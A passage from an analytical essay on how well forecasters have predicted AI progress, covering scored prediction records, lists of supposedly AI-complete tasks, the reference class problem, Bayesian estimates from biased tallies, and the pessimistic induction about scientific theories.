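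That October, Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took six to eighteen. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

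Todd's explanation suggests that these misses share a cause, so they are not separate evidence that forecasters are too cautious. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so his forecasts in both mathematics and programming were too low. If progress had slowed, the same forecasters would probably have been too optimistic about most of the same tests.

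In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence listed ten concrete tasks, two in each of five areas. It gave one task in each pair about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year, and the other about 20%.

| Area | 80% task | 20% task | Status on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Match a strong player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | First done, second not |
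| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | First unclear, second far off |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | Make a 10-minute film of festival quality | Neither done, first close |
| Making games | Make a simple visual novel | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | First probably done, second not |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Write a paper fit for a top journal | First done, second done "in spirit" |

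Planned Obsolescence's author concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the count alone doesn't show this. The probabilities imply five successes over the whole year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive at a steady rate, and between two and four had happened. The impression of speed comes mainly from mathematics, where the less likely task was nearly done within seven months. The author also admits choosing the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

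The birthday party shows that even a concrete task can be hard to score. The author delegated much of the checking to two AI models. One answered that an AI agent had probably organised such a party without anybody publishing it, and the other answered that none had. The wedding was easier to score, because wedding planning is lucrative and the author would expect to have heard of the first wedding that AI organised from start to finish.

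### Revenue, public opinion and deals

Errors in forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been more mixed. The 421 forecasters of 2025 expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of that year, but it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

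The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them a year later. It never edits their wording after publication. Of the 69 predictions that have fallen due, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if partial hits count as half.

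The forecasters grade their own predictions, so the partial hits deserve some suspicion, particularly as five of the ten latest verdicts were partial. The 48% score also does not measure how predictable AI is, because the forecasters deliberately choose unlikely events. They could have scored far better by predicting every year that nothing unusual would happen.

In July 2026 they broke down the results by subject, giving half credit for partial hits. Predictions about the industry's products and behaviour scored 75% and those about research 63%. Investment and geopolitics scored 38% each, though on only four predictions apiece. Several misses were predictions of deals that never went through, such as mergers of chip companies. Others came true too late. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United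 States and China. They graded this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In most of the misses they describe, they expected too much too soon, though they also wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade.

In the same 2022 tournament where forecasters underestimated AI progress, both superforecasters and experts expected too much improvement in climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, which covers 38 questions. This counts against the idea that careful forecasters are simply biased towards expecting little change.

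### When would AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven famous unsolved problems, and by 2025 it had recognised a solution to one. In summer 2025 LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the others, or substantially help to. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median answers of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Over a thousand researchers polled in December 2024 were more doubtful. Todd gives their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind as about 2054.

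It took about a year. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs, and it passed. Even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of the year.

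The doubters on the panel gave their reasons in enough detail to show which ones failed. A mathematician argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. That was true, but AI went from olympiad gold to Navier–Stokes in fourteen months. Others pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That base rate came from mathematicians working without much help from AI, so it had the same weakness as the survival curves for conjectures. Several thought AI would need entirely new architectures, which now looks wrong, since Claude is a large language model.

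The doubt about originality is harder to score. Some panellists thought a solution would take deep new concepts that AI couldn't supply. Nobody yet knows whether Alpöge's proof contains such concepts, because mathematicians have only begun to study it. A computer can confirm that each step is valid, but not whether the ideas are new.

None of these people said that the problem required general intelligence. But later writers could easily retell phrases such as "truly out of the box thinking" as that claim, and then count the Riemann hypothesis with chess and Go among the refuted claims.

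Some forecasters gave low probabilities because of the resolution rules. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after the solution appears in a suitable publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this delay, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast was lower than the typical expert's, even though he was much more optimistic about AI.

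The question also requires a panel of five mathematicians to agree that AI's part in a joint solution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Riemann hypothesis might not meet the last condition, because hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Experts are still working through it. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter and requires the AI to operate independently, whereas Alpöge worked with Claude. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

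The Clay Institute can't recognise either solution before late 2028 because of the two-year wait, so LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". The experts' 10% forecast will then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, whatever their reasons for it. A panellist who had foreseen both proofs but said 90% without checking the rules would get a much worse 0.81.

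## What would a fair reference class of predictions about generality look like?

Dated forecasts don't mention general intelligence, so the base rate for a new AI-completeness claim has to come from past claims of the same kind. People can reasonably disagree about which past claims are of the same kind.

Suppose a roboticist claims that no machine will cook a decent dinner in a stranger's kitchen until machines have general intelligence. One could compare the task with the three robot tasks in the 2016 expert survey, none of which machines have clearly done, or with all 32 tasks in the survey, of which they have done at least 16. One could also compare the claim with the three explicit claims about famous tasks, of which two have fallen. Taken at face value, these comparisons suggest a 0%, 50% or 67% chance that a narrow machine will cook the dinner first. (Only the last figure is about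 AI-completeness claims, and it comes from three cases.)

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and nothing about the new claim settles which class to use. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects everyone who uses probabilities, including people who think of a probability as a degree of belief and not as a frequency. Hans Reichenbach's older advice was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely, but it has fewer members. The usual margin of error for a share p among n cases is about

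2 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If half the claims in a class have fallen, the margin of error on that rate is 10 percentage points for a class of 100 and 50 points for a class of four. The narrowest class contains only the new claim, so it has no past outcomes from which to estimate a rate.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, though they can't solve it for a single case. With thousands of settled cases, one can check which of two reference classes came closer when they gave different answers. AI-completeness claims number in the dozens and most are unsettled, so this method isn't available for them.

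### Four candidate classes

The broadest candidate is every statement that AI will never do some task. This class is large and goes back further than the term "AI-complete". But if a generally intelligent machine writes a great symphony in 2040, the statement that machines will never write one is false, while the claim that doing so needs general intelligence is vindicated. A "never" statement is false whenever t(T) is finite, but an AI-completeness claim is false only when t(T) < t(G). The failure rate of "never" statements is therefore at least as high as that of AI-completeness claims about the same tasks.

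The class also mixes different kinds of claim. When Armstrong and Sotala sorted predictions about AI by type, they put outright impossibility results in the same category as the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology. Deutsch is describing a prerequisite for AI, so his view is closer to an AI-completeness claim than to a claim that AI will never be built.

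A reference class of only the tasks that somebody has called AI-complete is easy to search for and includes obscure tasks as well as famous ones. But it leaves out the best-known case, Hofstadter's claim about chess, because he made it in 1979, before the term existed. It also includes tasks for which the label meant little more than "very hard".

Precise claims are easier to score, and specialists should know more than journalists, but it is less clear who counts as a specialist. A claim that Go needs general intelligence is partly about Go and partly about intelligence, and a Go champion, a programmer and a psychologist would each know only some of what matters. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements over whether AGI will transform society depend less on technical facts than on how people read the history of technology, and they want a broader idea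 of expertise. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that expert judgement about AI timelines was poor. Requiring precision can also skew the reference class, because precise claims tend to be about measurable tasks, which machines learn sooner.

I think the best candidate is the class of claims that give a reason why the task needs generality, because we can then ask whether that reason applies to other tasks. Hofstadter thought that great chess required a mind able to step outside the game, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. We can learn little from that failure about text prediction, where the argument is that someone can rewrite any written test as a set of blanks to fill in. Armstrong et al. also found that explicit models do better than expert judgement, which is some support for preferring claims with reasons.

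However, whether a claim comes with a reason may be a matter of chance. Grace noticed that AI predictions based on authority looked much like the rest, a result in the misread spreadsheet column that nobody had been looking for. This didn't surprise her, since the same person may give reasons one day and not the next. A scorer who already knows that a task has been automated will also find it easy to dismiss the reason as weak and leave the claim out.

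These difficulties mostly come from requiring claims to be precise, made by experts or supported by reasons before including them. A fair class could instead include every explicit claim about generality and record whether it is precise, who made it and what reason they gave. Readers could then compare claims grouped by these features, and those who distrust experts could ignore the information about expertise without collecting the claims again.

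### Conditions for a fair class

A class built this way should meet seven conditions.

1. Each claim has a date earlier than its outcome. Otherwise, people can add claims once they know which tasks machines have done.
2. The text explicitly says that the task needs general intelligence, or that no machine will do it before general intelligence arrives. A forecast that something will take a century can fail without telling us anything about generality.
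3. The claims come from a fixed sampling frame, such as one book, one survey or one dated version of a list. People who collect claims from memory will remember chess.
4. The scorer keeps every item in the frame, including the dull ones, the open ones and the vague ones, which widen the range of possible results.
5. One cut-off date applies to all items. A scorer who can choose when to stop will be tempted to stop just after an interesting success.
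6. The judges did not choose the items. Someone who picks the claims to make a point will probably also decide the doubtful cases in its favour.
7. The scorer records which system did each task and what else that system could do.

The last condition lets people with different definitions of general intelligence use the same record. It also helps them judge what success at one task means for others. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) thought Deep Blue had mostly taught us that a computer could play chess well without techniques that carry over to other things. AlphaGo looked to him more like fairly general techniques applied to Go. Recording both games only as "done" would lose this difference.

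His essay also gives a reason to expect the early entries in any such class to be unusual. Nobody knows in advance how much thought a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage will be those whose difficulty people had overestimated most. If AI did something impressive in 1974, he writes, that was because the task turned out to have an easy solution. Even in a class that met all seven conditions, the claims refuted early would include more of these overestimated tasks than the claims still open.

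### How volunteers scored Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009 in detail. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) is a good model for sampling and judging such predictions. Armstrong split the description into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them. The book was the sampling frame, so neither he nor the volunteers could leave out boring or inconvenient statements.

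Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and judged as many as they liked. If everyone had started at the first page, the early statements would have received most of the attention. Eighteen people signed up and nine delivered, judging between 10 and 172 statements each. Armstrong told the volunteers to work out what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words like "routinely", not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous, and not to mark a statement down for being trivial. He set the cut-off at 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years.

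The volunteers could answer true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their 531 answers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the answers, but giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference.

A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, had almost the same instructions but could choose which statements to judge. They marked 30% true or weakly true. Together they covered all but one of the statements, so they can't have got a lower figure by avoiding the ones Kurzweil got right. Most of the difference must come from the judges themselves.

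Kurzweil also assessed his own predictions, and by one of his counts 127 of 147 were correct. The software engineer Dan Luu later checked a different set, the predictions listed on Wikipedia, and found 7% accurate.

| Judge | Predictions judged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 of his own | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements from one book | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% |
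| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

These are all scores for one man's predictions. The two groups of volunteers differ by 12 percentage points on nearly the same statements, so the larger gaps are probably due partly to the choice of predictions and partly to the judges. Luu's wider study of futurists shows how hard it is to keep to a sampling frame. He began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found that all of them had poor records, and then added some better forecasters from memory for comparison. He admits that this could bias the results.

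Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's picture of 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Half the answers were a flat "false". The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to judge the predictions against the world of 2019 and ignore COVID-19. Kurzweil had expected most meetings and teaching to be remote. That was false at the end of 2019 but roughly true for a while a few months later, so a slightly later cut-off would have improved his score for a reason he hadn't foreseen.

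An evaluator who has chosen a frame must still decide how to divide its contents into items. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Counted as a single prediction, the sentence would be wrong rather than half right. The same problem arises when a list of AI-complete problems includes both "computer vision" and "object recognition", which is part of computer vision.

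### A count from three lists

Three short lists can show how much these choices matter for claims about generality. One is the list of AI-complete problems in Wikipedia's article on the subject, as of about 2024. It has six headings, or ten entries if you count the subproblems separately.

The other two lists involve Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI. When Elon Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus named five things AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if AI did at least three. Days later Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake to $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. In December 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of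 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight by the end of 2027. They kept four of the 2022 tasks and dropped cooking because they didn't want the bet to depend on progress in hardware.

Without the repeats, the three lists contain 21 tasks. In the table, "done" means machines have done the task on any reasonable reading, and "depends" means they have done it only on some readings. The author both chose the lists and judged the tasks, so this count breaks the condition about judges, and other people would decide several cases differently.

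| Task | List | Status in December 2026 | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Wikipedia | Done | Specialised |
| Text mining | Wikipedia | Done | Specialised |
| Word-sense disambiguation | Wikipedia | Done | General-purpose; specialised at an easier standard |
| Machine translation | Wikipedia | Depends: everyday text, or novels | Both |
| Natural language understanding | Wikipedia | Depends: conversation, or everything a person understands | General-purpose |
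| Autonomous driving | Wikipedia | Depends: city rides, or anywhere without help | Specialised |
| Peer review of research | Wikipedia | Depends: a useful report, or a good referee's judgement | General-purpose |
| Bongard problems | Wikipedia | Depends: similar puzzles, or the original drawings | General-purpose |
| Computer vision | Wikipedia | Not done | |
| Unexpected circumstances in any real-world problem | Wikipedia | Not done | |
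| Follow a film and explain it | 2022 and 2024 | Depends: the plot, or every joke and motive | General-purpose |
| Read a novel and answer questions | 2022 and 2024 | Done | General-purpose |
| Cook in any kitchen | 2022 | Not done | |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 2022 and 2024 | Depends: code that works, or code with no bugs | General-purpose |
| Turn published proofs into checkable form | 2022 and 2024 | Done | General-purpose |
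| Write short biographies and obituaries | 2024 | Depends: accurate, or as good as The New York Times | General-purpose |
| Learn almost any new video game | 2024 | Depends: small puzzle games, or commercial ones | General-purpose |
| Write legal briefs with no invented cases | 2024 | Depends: one good brief, or every brief | General-purpose |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | 2024 | Not done | |
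| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | 2024 | Not done | |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | 2024 | Depends: whether mathematics counts | General-purpose |

(A Bongard problem shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to find the rule that separates them.)

To score these as AI-completeness claims, a judge must decide whether to count only the tasks marked "done" or, more leniently, also those marked "depends", and whether today's general-purpose models have general intelligence. If they do, only a success by a specialised system refutes the claim; otherwise, a success by any system does.

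| List | Strict, specialised systems only | Strict, any system | Lenient, specialised systems only | Lenient, any system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (10) | 2 (20%) | 3 (30%) | 5 (50%) | 8 (80%) |
| Marcus, 2022 (5) | 0 | 2 (40%) | 0 | 4 (80%) |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 (10) | 0 | 2 (20%) | 0 | 8 (80%) |
| All 21 tasks | 2 (10%) | 5 (24%) | 5 (24%) | 16 (76%) |

For someone who thinks that general intelligence has not arrived, the choice of list matters less than the judging. The strict share ranges from 20% to 40% across the lists and the lenient share is 80% on all of them, so going from strict to lenient adds between 40 and 60 points. (The exact agreement at 80% is a coincidence. If a breakthrough in mathematics isn't a Nobel-calibre discovery, the figure for the 2024 list is 70%.)

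The choice of list matters a great deal for someone who thinks today's models are generally intelligent. A lenient judge with this view finds that half the claims on Wikipedia's list have failed, but none of those on the other two lists. Marcus wrote his tasks after people had begun trying general-purpose models on almost everything, so specialised systems rarely had the chance to do them first.

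The failure rate also depends on how one divides Wikipedia's list. If one counts only its six headings, no claim has failed on a strict judgement and four (67%) have failed on a lenient one. The three tasks that count as done on the strict judgement are all subproblems.

None of the lists meets all the conditions. Only Wikipedia's list presents each task as needing general intelligence, but it breaks the rule about dates. Machines had matched estimated human performance at recognising objects in photographs nine years before this version of the list, and text mining and word-sense disambiguation were also within reach of machines by 2024. Removing those three leaves seven tasks and lowers the strict share from 30% to zero. Some entries also have weak references. The one for autonomous driving is an interview with Musk, and the one for peer review is a magazine article whose headline says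 that if AI can fix peer review, it can do anything.

Marcus wrote that if AI managed only one or two of his five tasks, nobody could say it had achieved "the general part in artificial general intelligence", and in June 2024 he added that a single system must do at least three. He didn't claim that each task needs general intelligence, so each of his lists can be read as a single AI-completeness claim, that no machine will do the required number of tasks before machines have general intelligence.

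Read this way, the claims are hard to refute. On a lenient judgement, AI has done four of Marcus's five tasks, more than the three he required, though a single system would still have to do them. If his threshold is treated as a definition of general intelligence, any system that meets it is generally intelligent, so the claim could never fail. But Marcus also gave a separate definition, an intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. The claim would be false if a system did three of the tasks and still fell short of that definition. It therefore matters that he wrote the definition before any system had passed the test.

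The lenient count for the 2024 list is eight, the number Brundage needs, while the strict count is two. The bet leaves such cases to judges whom both men accept. The judges may decide that a task is feasible even if nobody has tried it, provided it would require no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They may also allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage later made the "arbitrary proofs" task much easier to judge by specifying a test that requires success on all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics.

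Most of the other tasks have no such test. One reader of the bet objected that a system could produce a single brief without invented cases by luck, and another pointed out that 10,000 lines of code might be an operating system or something far simpler. Several readers complained that hardly any people can write a prize-winning book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A machine could therefore have general intelligence and still fail at those tasks.

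The required number of successes can matter as much as the tasks. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On the same site, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would happen before 2030. Neither deadline has passed, so the tasks not yet achieved on both lists are still open, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate would count only the few years they have survived so far.

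### Asking experts in advance

Since old lists meet so few of the conditions, it may be easier to build a fair class from new claims. Yudkowsky tried something close to this at a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do in the next two years.

After a silence, two of the panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, the pronoun questions that Levesque had proposed as a test of thinking. Systems then got 50% or 60% of them right, and the panellist was quite confident they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years, whatever techniques people used.

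The answer about Winograd schemas was right, but not by much. Within months, Yudkowsky learned of a method that scored up to 70%, and he was writing in 2017, when the prediction had about a year left to run. Kocijan and colleagues date the first score above 90% on the standard set to November 2019, after the two years were over. The dishwasher was a safer choice. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published later, still included a version of it among the milestones AI had yet to reach. That version also required the robot to wash the dishes and stack them in a cabinet, in less than 120% of the average human time.

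Yudkowsky concluded that confident claims that AGI is distant did not come from a worked-out model of progress, since someone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to name something impossible in two. But both answers the panellists gave held up, which suggests that those who spoke knew their field quite well. The others may have stayed silent out of ignorance or proper caution, and Yudkowsky himself credits them with realising how hard the question was.

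The question has advantages as a way of collecting claims, because everyone hears the same wording, the answers have a date and a deadline, and the experts choose the tasks before anyone knows the outcome. But only two panellists answered, and people who answer are probably more confident than those who decline, so a record should include both. Naming a task in public can also affect whether it gets done. Yudkowsky suspected the panellists were worried that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and was at the conference, would have his company do whatever they named if it wasn't hard enough.

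To collect AI-completeness claims, one would have to ask for the least impressive task that no machine will do before general intelligence arrives, rather than within two years. A reader of the essay who helped run surveys of machine learning researchers wondered whether to ask them something like the two-year question, and a survey could easily include both versions.

Asking experts to name the "least impressive" task would still distort the base rate. Suppose an expert believes that 50 tasks need general intelligence and is wrong only about the five easiest. If she names the easiest one, her recorded claim will prove false, and a reference class of such answers will show a 100% failure rate for someone who was right about 90% of the tasks. Asking each expert about a few tasks drawn at random from a long list, as the 2016 survey did, would avoid this.

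## How much should the record change belief in a new claim?

Bayes' theorem is the standard tool for someone deciding how far a list of past AI-completeness claims should change her belief in a new one, such as the roboticist's claim about cooking dinner in a stranger's kitchen. For each hypothesis, she multiplies its earlier probability by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A hypothesis becomes more probable only if the evidence was more probable under it than under its rivals.

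### Three estimates from one record

Suppose people have made 20 AI-completeness claims, of which 12 have fallen. Suppose also that everyone has waited long enough for every false claim to fall, so the other 8 are true. (Nobody has waited that long for real claims, which makes real estimates shakier than these.)

Let θ be the share of all such claims that are false. Someone with no opinion about θ can treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Before she sees the list, she therefore gives a new claim a 50% chance of being false. If the claims are independent of one another, the probability of this record is proportional to

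θ¹² × (1 − θ)⁸,

with one factor of θ for each fallen claim and one factor of 1 − θ for each that stands. The record is about 500 times as probable if 60% of claims are false as it is if 90% are. Weighting every value of θ by this probability and taking the average gives

(12 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 13/22 ≈ 59%.

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary claims, one fallen and one standing. A complete list of 20 claims has moved her estimate by nine percentage points.

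Now suppose that only fallen claims could get onto the list, and she sees 12 of them. The same formula would give 13/14, or 93%, but it assumes that a standing claim would have appeared on the list too. Here, the probability that every listed claim fell is 1, whether 10% of all claims are false or 90% are. Because that probability is the same under every hypothesis, her estimate should stay at 50%. The length of the list would help only if she had some idea how many claims people had made.

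The real tally is probably a little better than that, because people do occasionally mention claims that still stand. If a standing claim is a tenth as likely to get onto the list as a fallen one, the probability that a listed claim is a fallen one is

θ / (θ + 0.1 × (1 − θ)).

Twelve fallen claims out of twelve then give an estimate of about 75%. The same list can justify any estimate from 50% to 93%, depending on how likely a claim that still stands is to be listed, and nobody has measured that likelihood.

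Even a complete list can mislead if its claims tend to stand or fall together. Suppose any two of the 20 claims have a correlation of 0.5. With 60% of claims false, this means that if one claim falls, another has an 80% chance of falling, and if one stands, another has only a 30% chance. When n cases all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

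independent cases. Here that is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9. Keeping the share of fallen claims at 60%, she has the equivalent of 1.14 fallen claims out of 1.9, and the estimate becomes (1.14 + 1) / (1.9 + 2), or about 55%. This is an approximation, but it gives a good idea of the size of the effect. The loss is more obvious when the record is more lopsided.

| Correlation between claims | Equivalent number of independent claims | Estimate if 12 of 20 fell | Estimate if 19 of 20 fell |
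|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 59% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 58% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 57% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 55% | 72% |

Collecting more claims helps surprisingly little. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million claims would be worth no more than two independent ones.

### Why claims fall together

Nobody has measured the correlation between AI-completeness claims, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think the correlation is well above zero. Within a few years, language models succeeded at Winograd schemas and text prediction and made translation much better. They can also do many of the language tasks in the 2016 expert survey. If training on text had worked badly, most of these tasks would probably still be unsolved, so counting them as separate failures of expert judgement mostly means counting one discovery several times.

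Claims about physical tasks may all remain open for a similar reason. Folding laundry, assembling LEGO and cooking dinner all require a robot to handle unfamiliar objects and recover when something slips, and no collection of recorded movements matches the internet's collection of text. A single missing ingredient, such as this data, could explain why six claims about household tasks are still open, so they shouldn't count as six separate confirmations that such tasks need general intelligence. Figure's robots succeeded about six times as often at household chores if they had first learned from recorded human behaviour. If a later method makes robots reliable at these tasks, several claims could be refuted in the same year.

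The failure of earlier AI-completeness claims about language tasks is weaker evidence against a similar claim about a task still undone in late 2026 than it would have been in 2018. The earlier claims failed for a shared reason, the arrival of models that could do the tasks, but people have probably already tried those models on the remaining task without success.

### The graveyard of scientific theories

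Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar inference. Scientific realists hold that our most successful theories are at least approximately true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle. Their opponents reply that many theories succeeded for a while and then proved false, so today's successful theories will probably prove false too. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this argument, called the pessimistic induction, as a challenge from history.

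*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) gives the most famous list of such theories. Its twelve entries include phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and the optical aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. These theories had evidence behind them. For example, Augustin Fresnel's aether theory of light implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a round disc's shadow, and an experiment showed that it does. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to real things, one could find "half a dozen" whose terms do not. If we treat this guess as a rate, a successful theory today would have one chance in seven of being true.

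Laudan had not counted cases, and he admitted that a proper test would require a far more extensive search of the historical record. Most critics attacked his examples. Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that they didn't need to, because the inference fails even if the history is right. When true theories are rare, most successful theories can be false even though success is a reliable sign of truth.

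Magnus and Callender (2004) explain the point with a medical test in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. A positive result is therefore wrong about 98% of the time, even though the test is wrong about only 5% of healthy people.

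An expert's conviction that a task needs general intelligence is a test of this kind. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tasks need general intelligence, and that experts recognise all 20 but also wrongly pick 5% of the other 980. Narrow machines then do 900 of those 980, and the experts judge the remaining 100 tasks with the same error rate.

| Tasks under consideration | Correct claims | False claims | Share of claims that are false |
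|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | 49 | 71% |
| The 100 still undone | 20 | 4 | 17% |

The experts have become no better at judging, but their claims are much more likely to be true because most of the tasks that could mislead them have gone. Someone who applied the old rate of 71% to their new claims would be badly wrong. (The real improvement might be smaller, since the tasks that take longest to automate may also be the hardest to judge.)

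Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, replies that Lewis has misunderstood what Laudan was trying to prove. On Saatsi's reading, Laudan starts by assuming that success is a reliable sign of truth. It would follow that most current successful theories are true and that the past theories that contradict them are false. But many of those past theories were also successful, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. The argument involves no prediction about which theories will be overturned. Saatsi also objects that Lewis's notion of reliability depends on the number of theories that were both false and unsuccessful. It is unclear whether that number should include only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything in the journals.

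That objection also applies to the example of the 1,000 tasks, because anyone can make the experts look more accurate by listing every recipe in a cookbook as a separate task that they rightly thought easy. But Saatsi's own version of the argument doesn't transfer easily to AI. It requires that *most* of the successful theories in a pool turned out to be false. The corresponding premise is that most of the tasks experts were convinced about did not need general intelligence, and the tally can't establish that.

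The philosopher Moti Mizrahi proposed using random samples to settle how often scientific theories survive. In *The pessimistic induction* (2013), he sampled 40 theories and 40 laws and found that most had survived. Another philosopher, K. Brad Wray, called this work preliminary, so Mizrahi took a new sample in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for words such as "theory" and "entity", and picked 40 of the 1,046 results at random. Scientists still accept 32 of them, have abandoned 3 and are debating 5.

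A survival rate of 80% is far from one in seven, but random sampling can't remove a bias in the source. Ruhmkorff points out in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* that the scientific reference works used for the earlier sample may cover current theories more fully than abandoned ones. In the later sample, some of the survivors are also correlated. The 32 survivors include the ion, the ion pair, the radical ion, the counterion, the ion atmosphere and ionization energy. If chemists had stopped believing in ions, all six would have been abandoned together.

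Ruhmkorff also objects that past failures can make the remaining candidates more credible. If Hercule Poirot clears five suspects, he should suspect the others more, not conclude that nobody committed the murder. Rival theories of the same thing are like suspects because at most one can be true.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that exactly one of 100 tasks needs general intelligence, and 10% sure that none does, so each task has a 0.9% chance of being the one. After narrow machines have done 90 of the tasks, Ruhmkorff's formula gives a 53% chance that none of the 100 needs general intelligence. But the chance for each of the ten remaining tasks also rises, to 4.7%. The successes therefore make each remaining claim of AI-completeness more plausible, even though they make it less likely that any task on the list is AI-complete. This result depends on assuming that at most one task needs general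 intelligence. There is little reason to assume that, because several tasks could need it, whereas rival theories exclude one another.

### When the methods change

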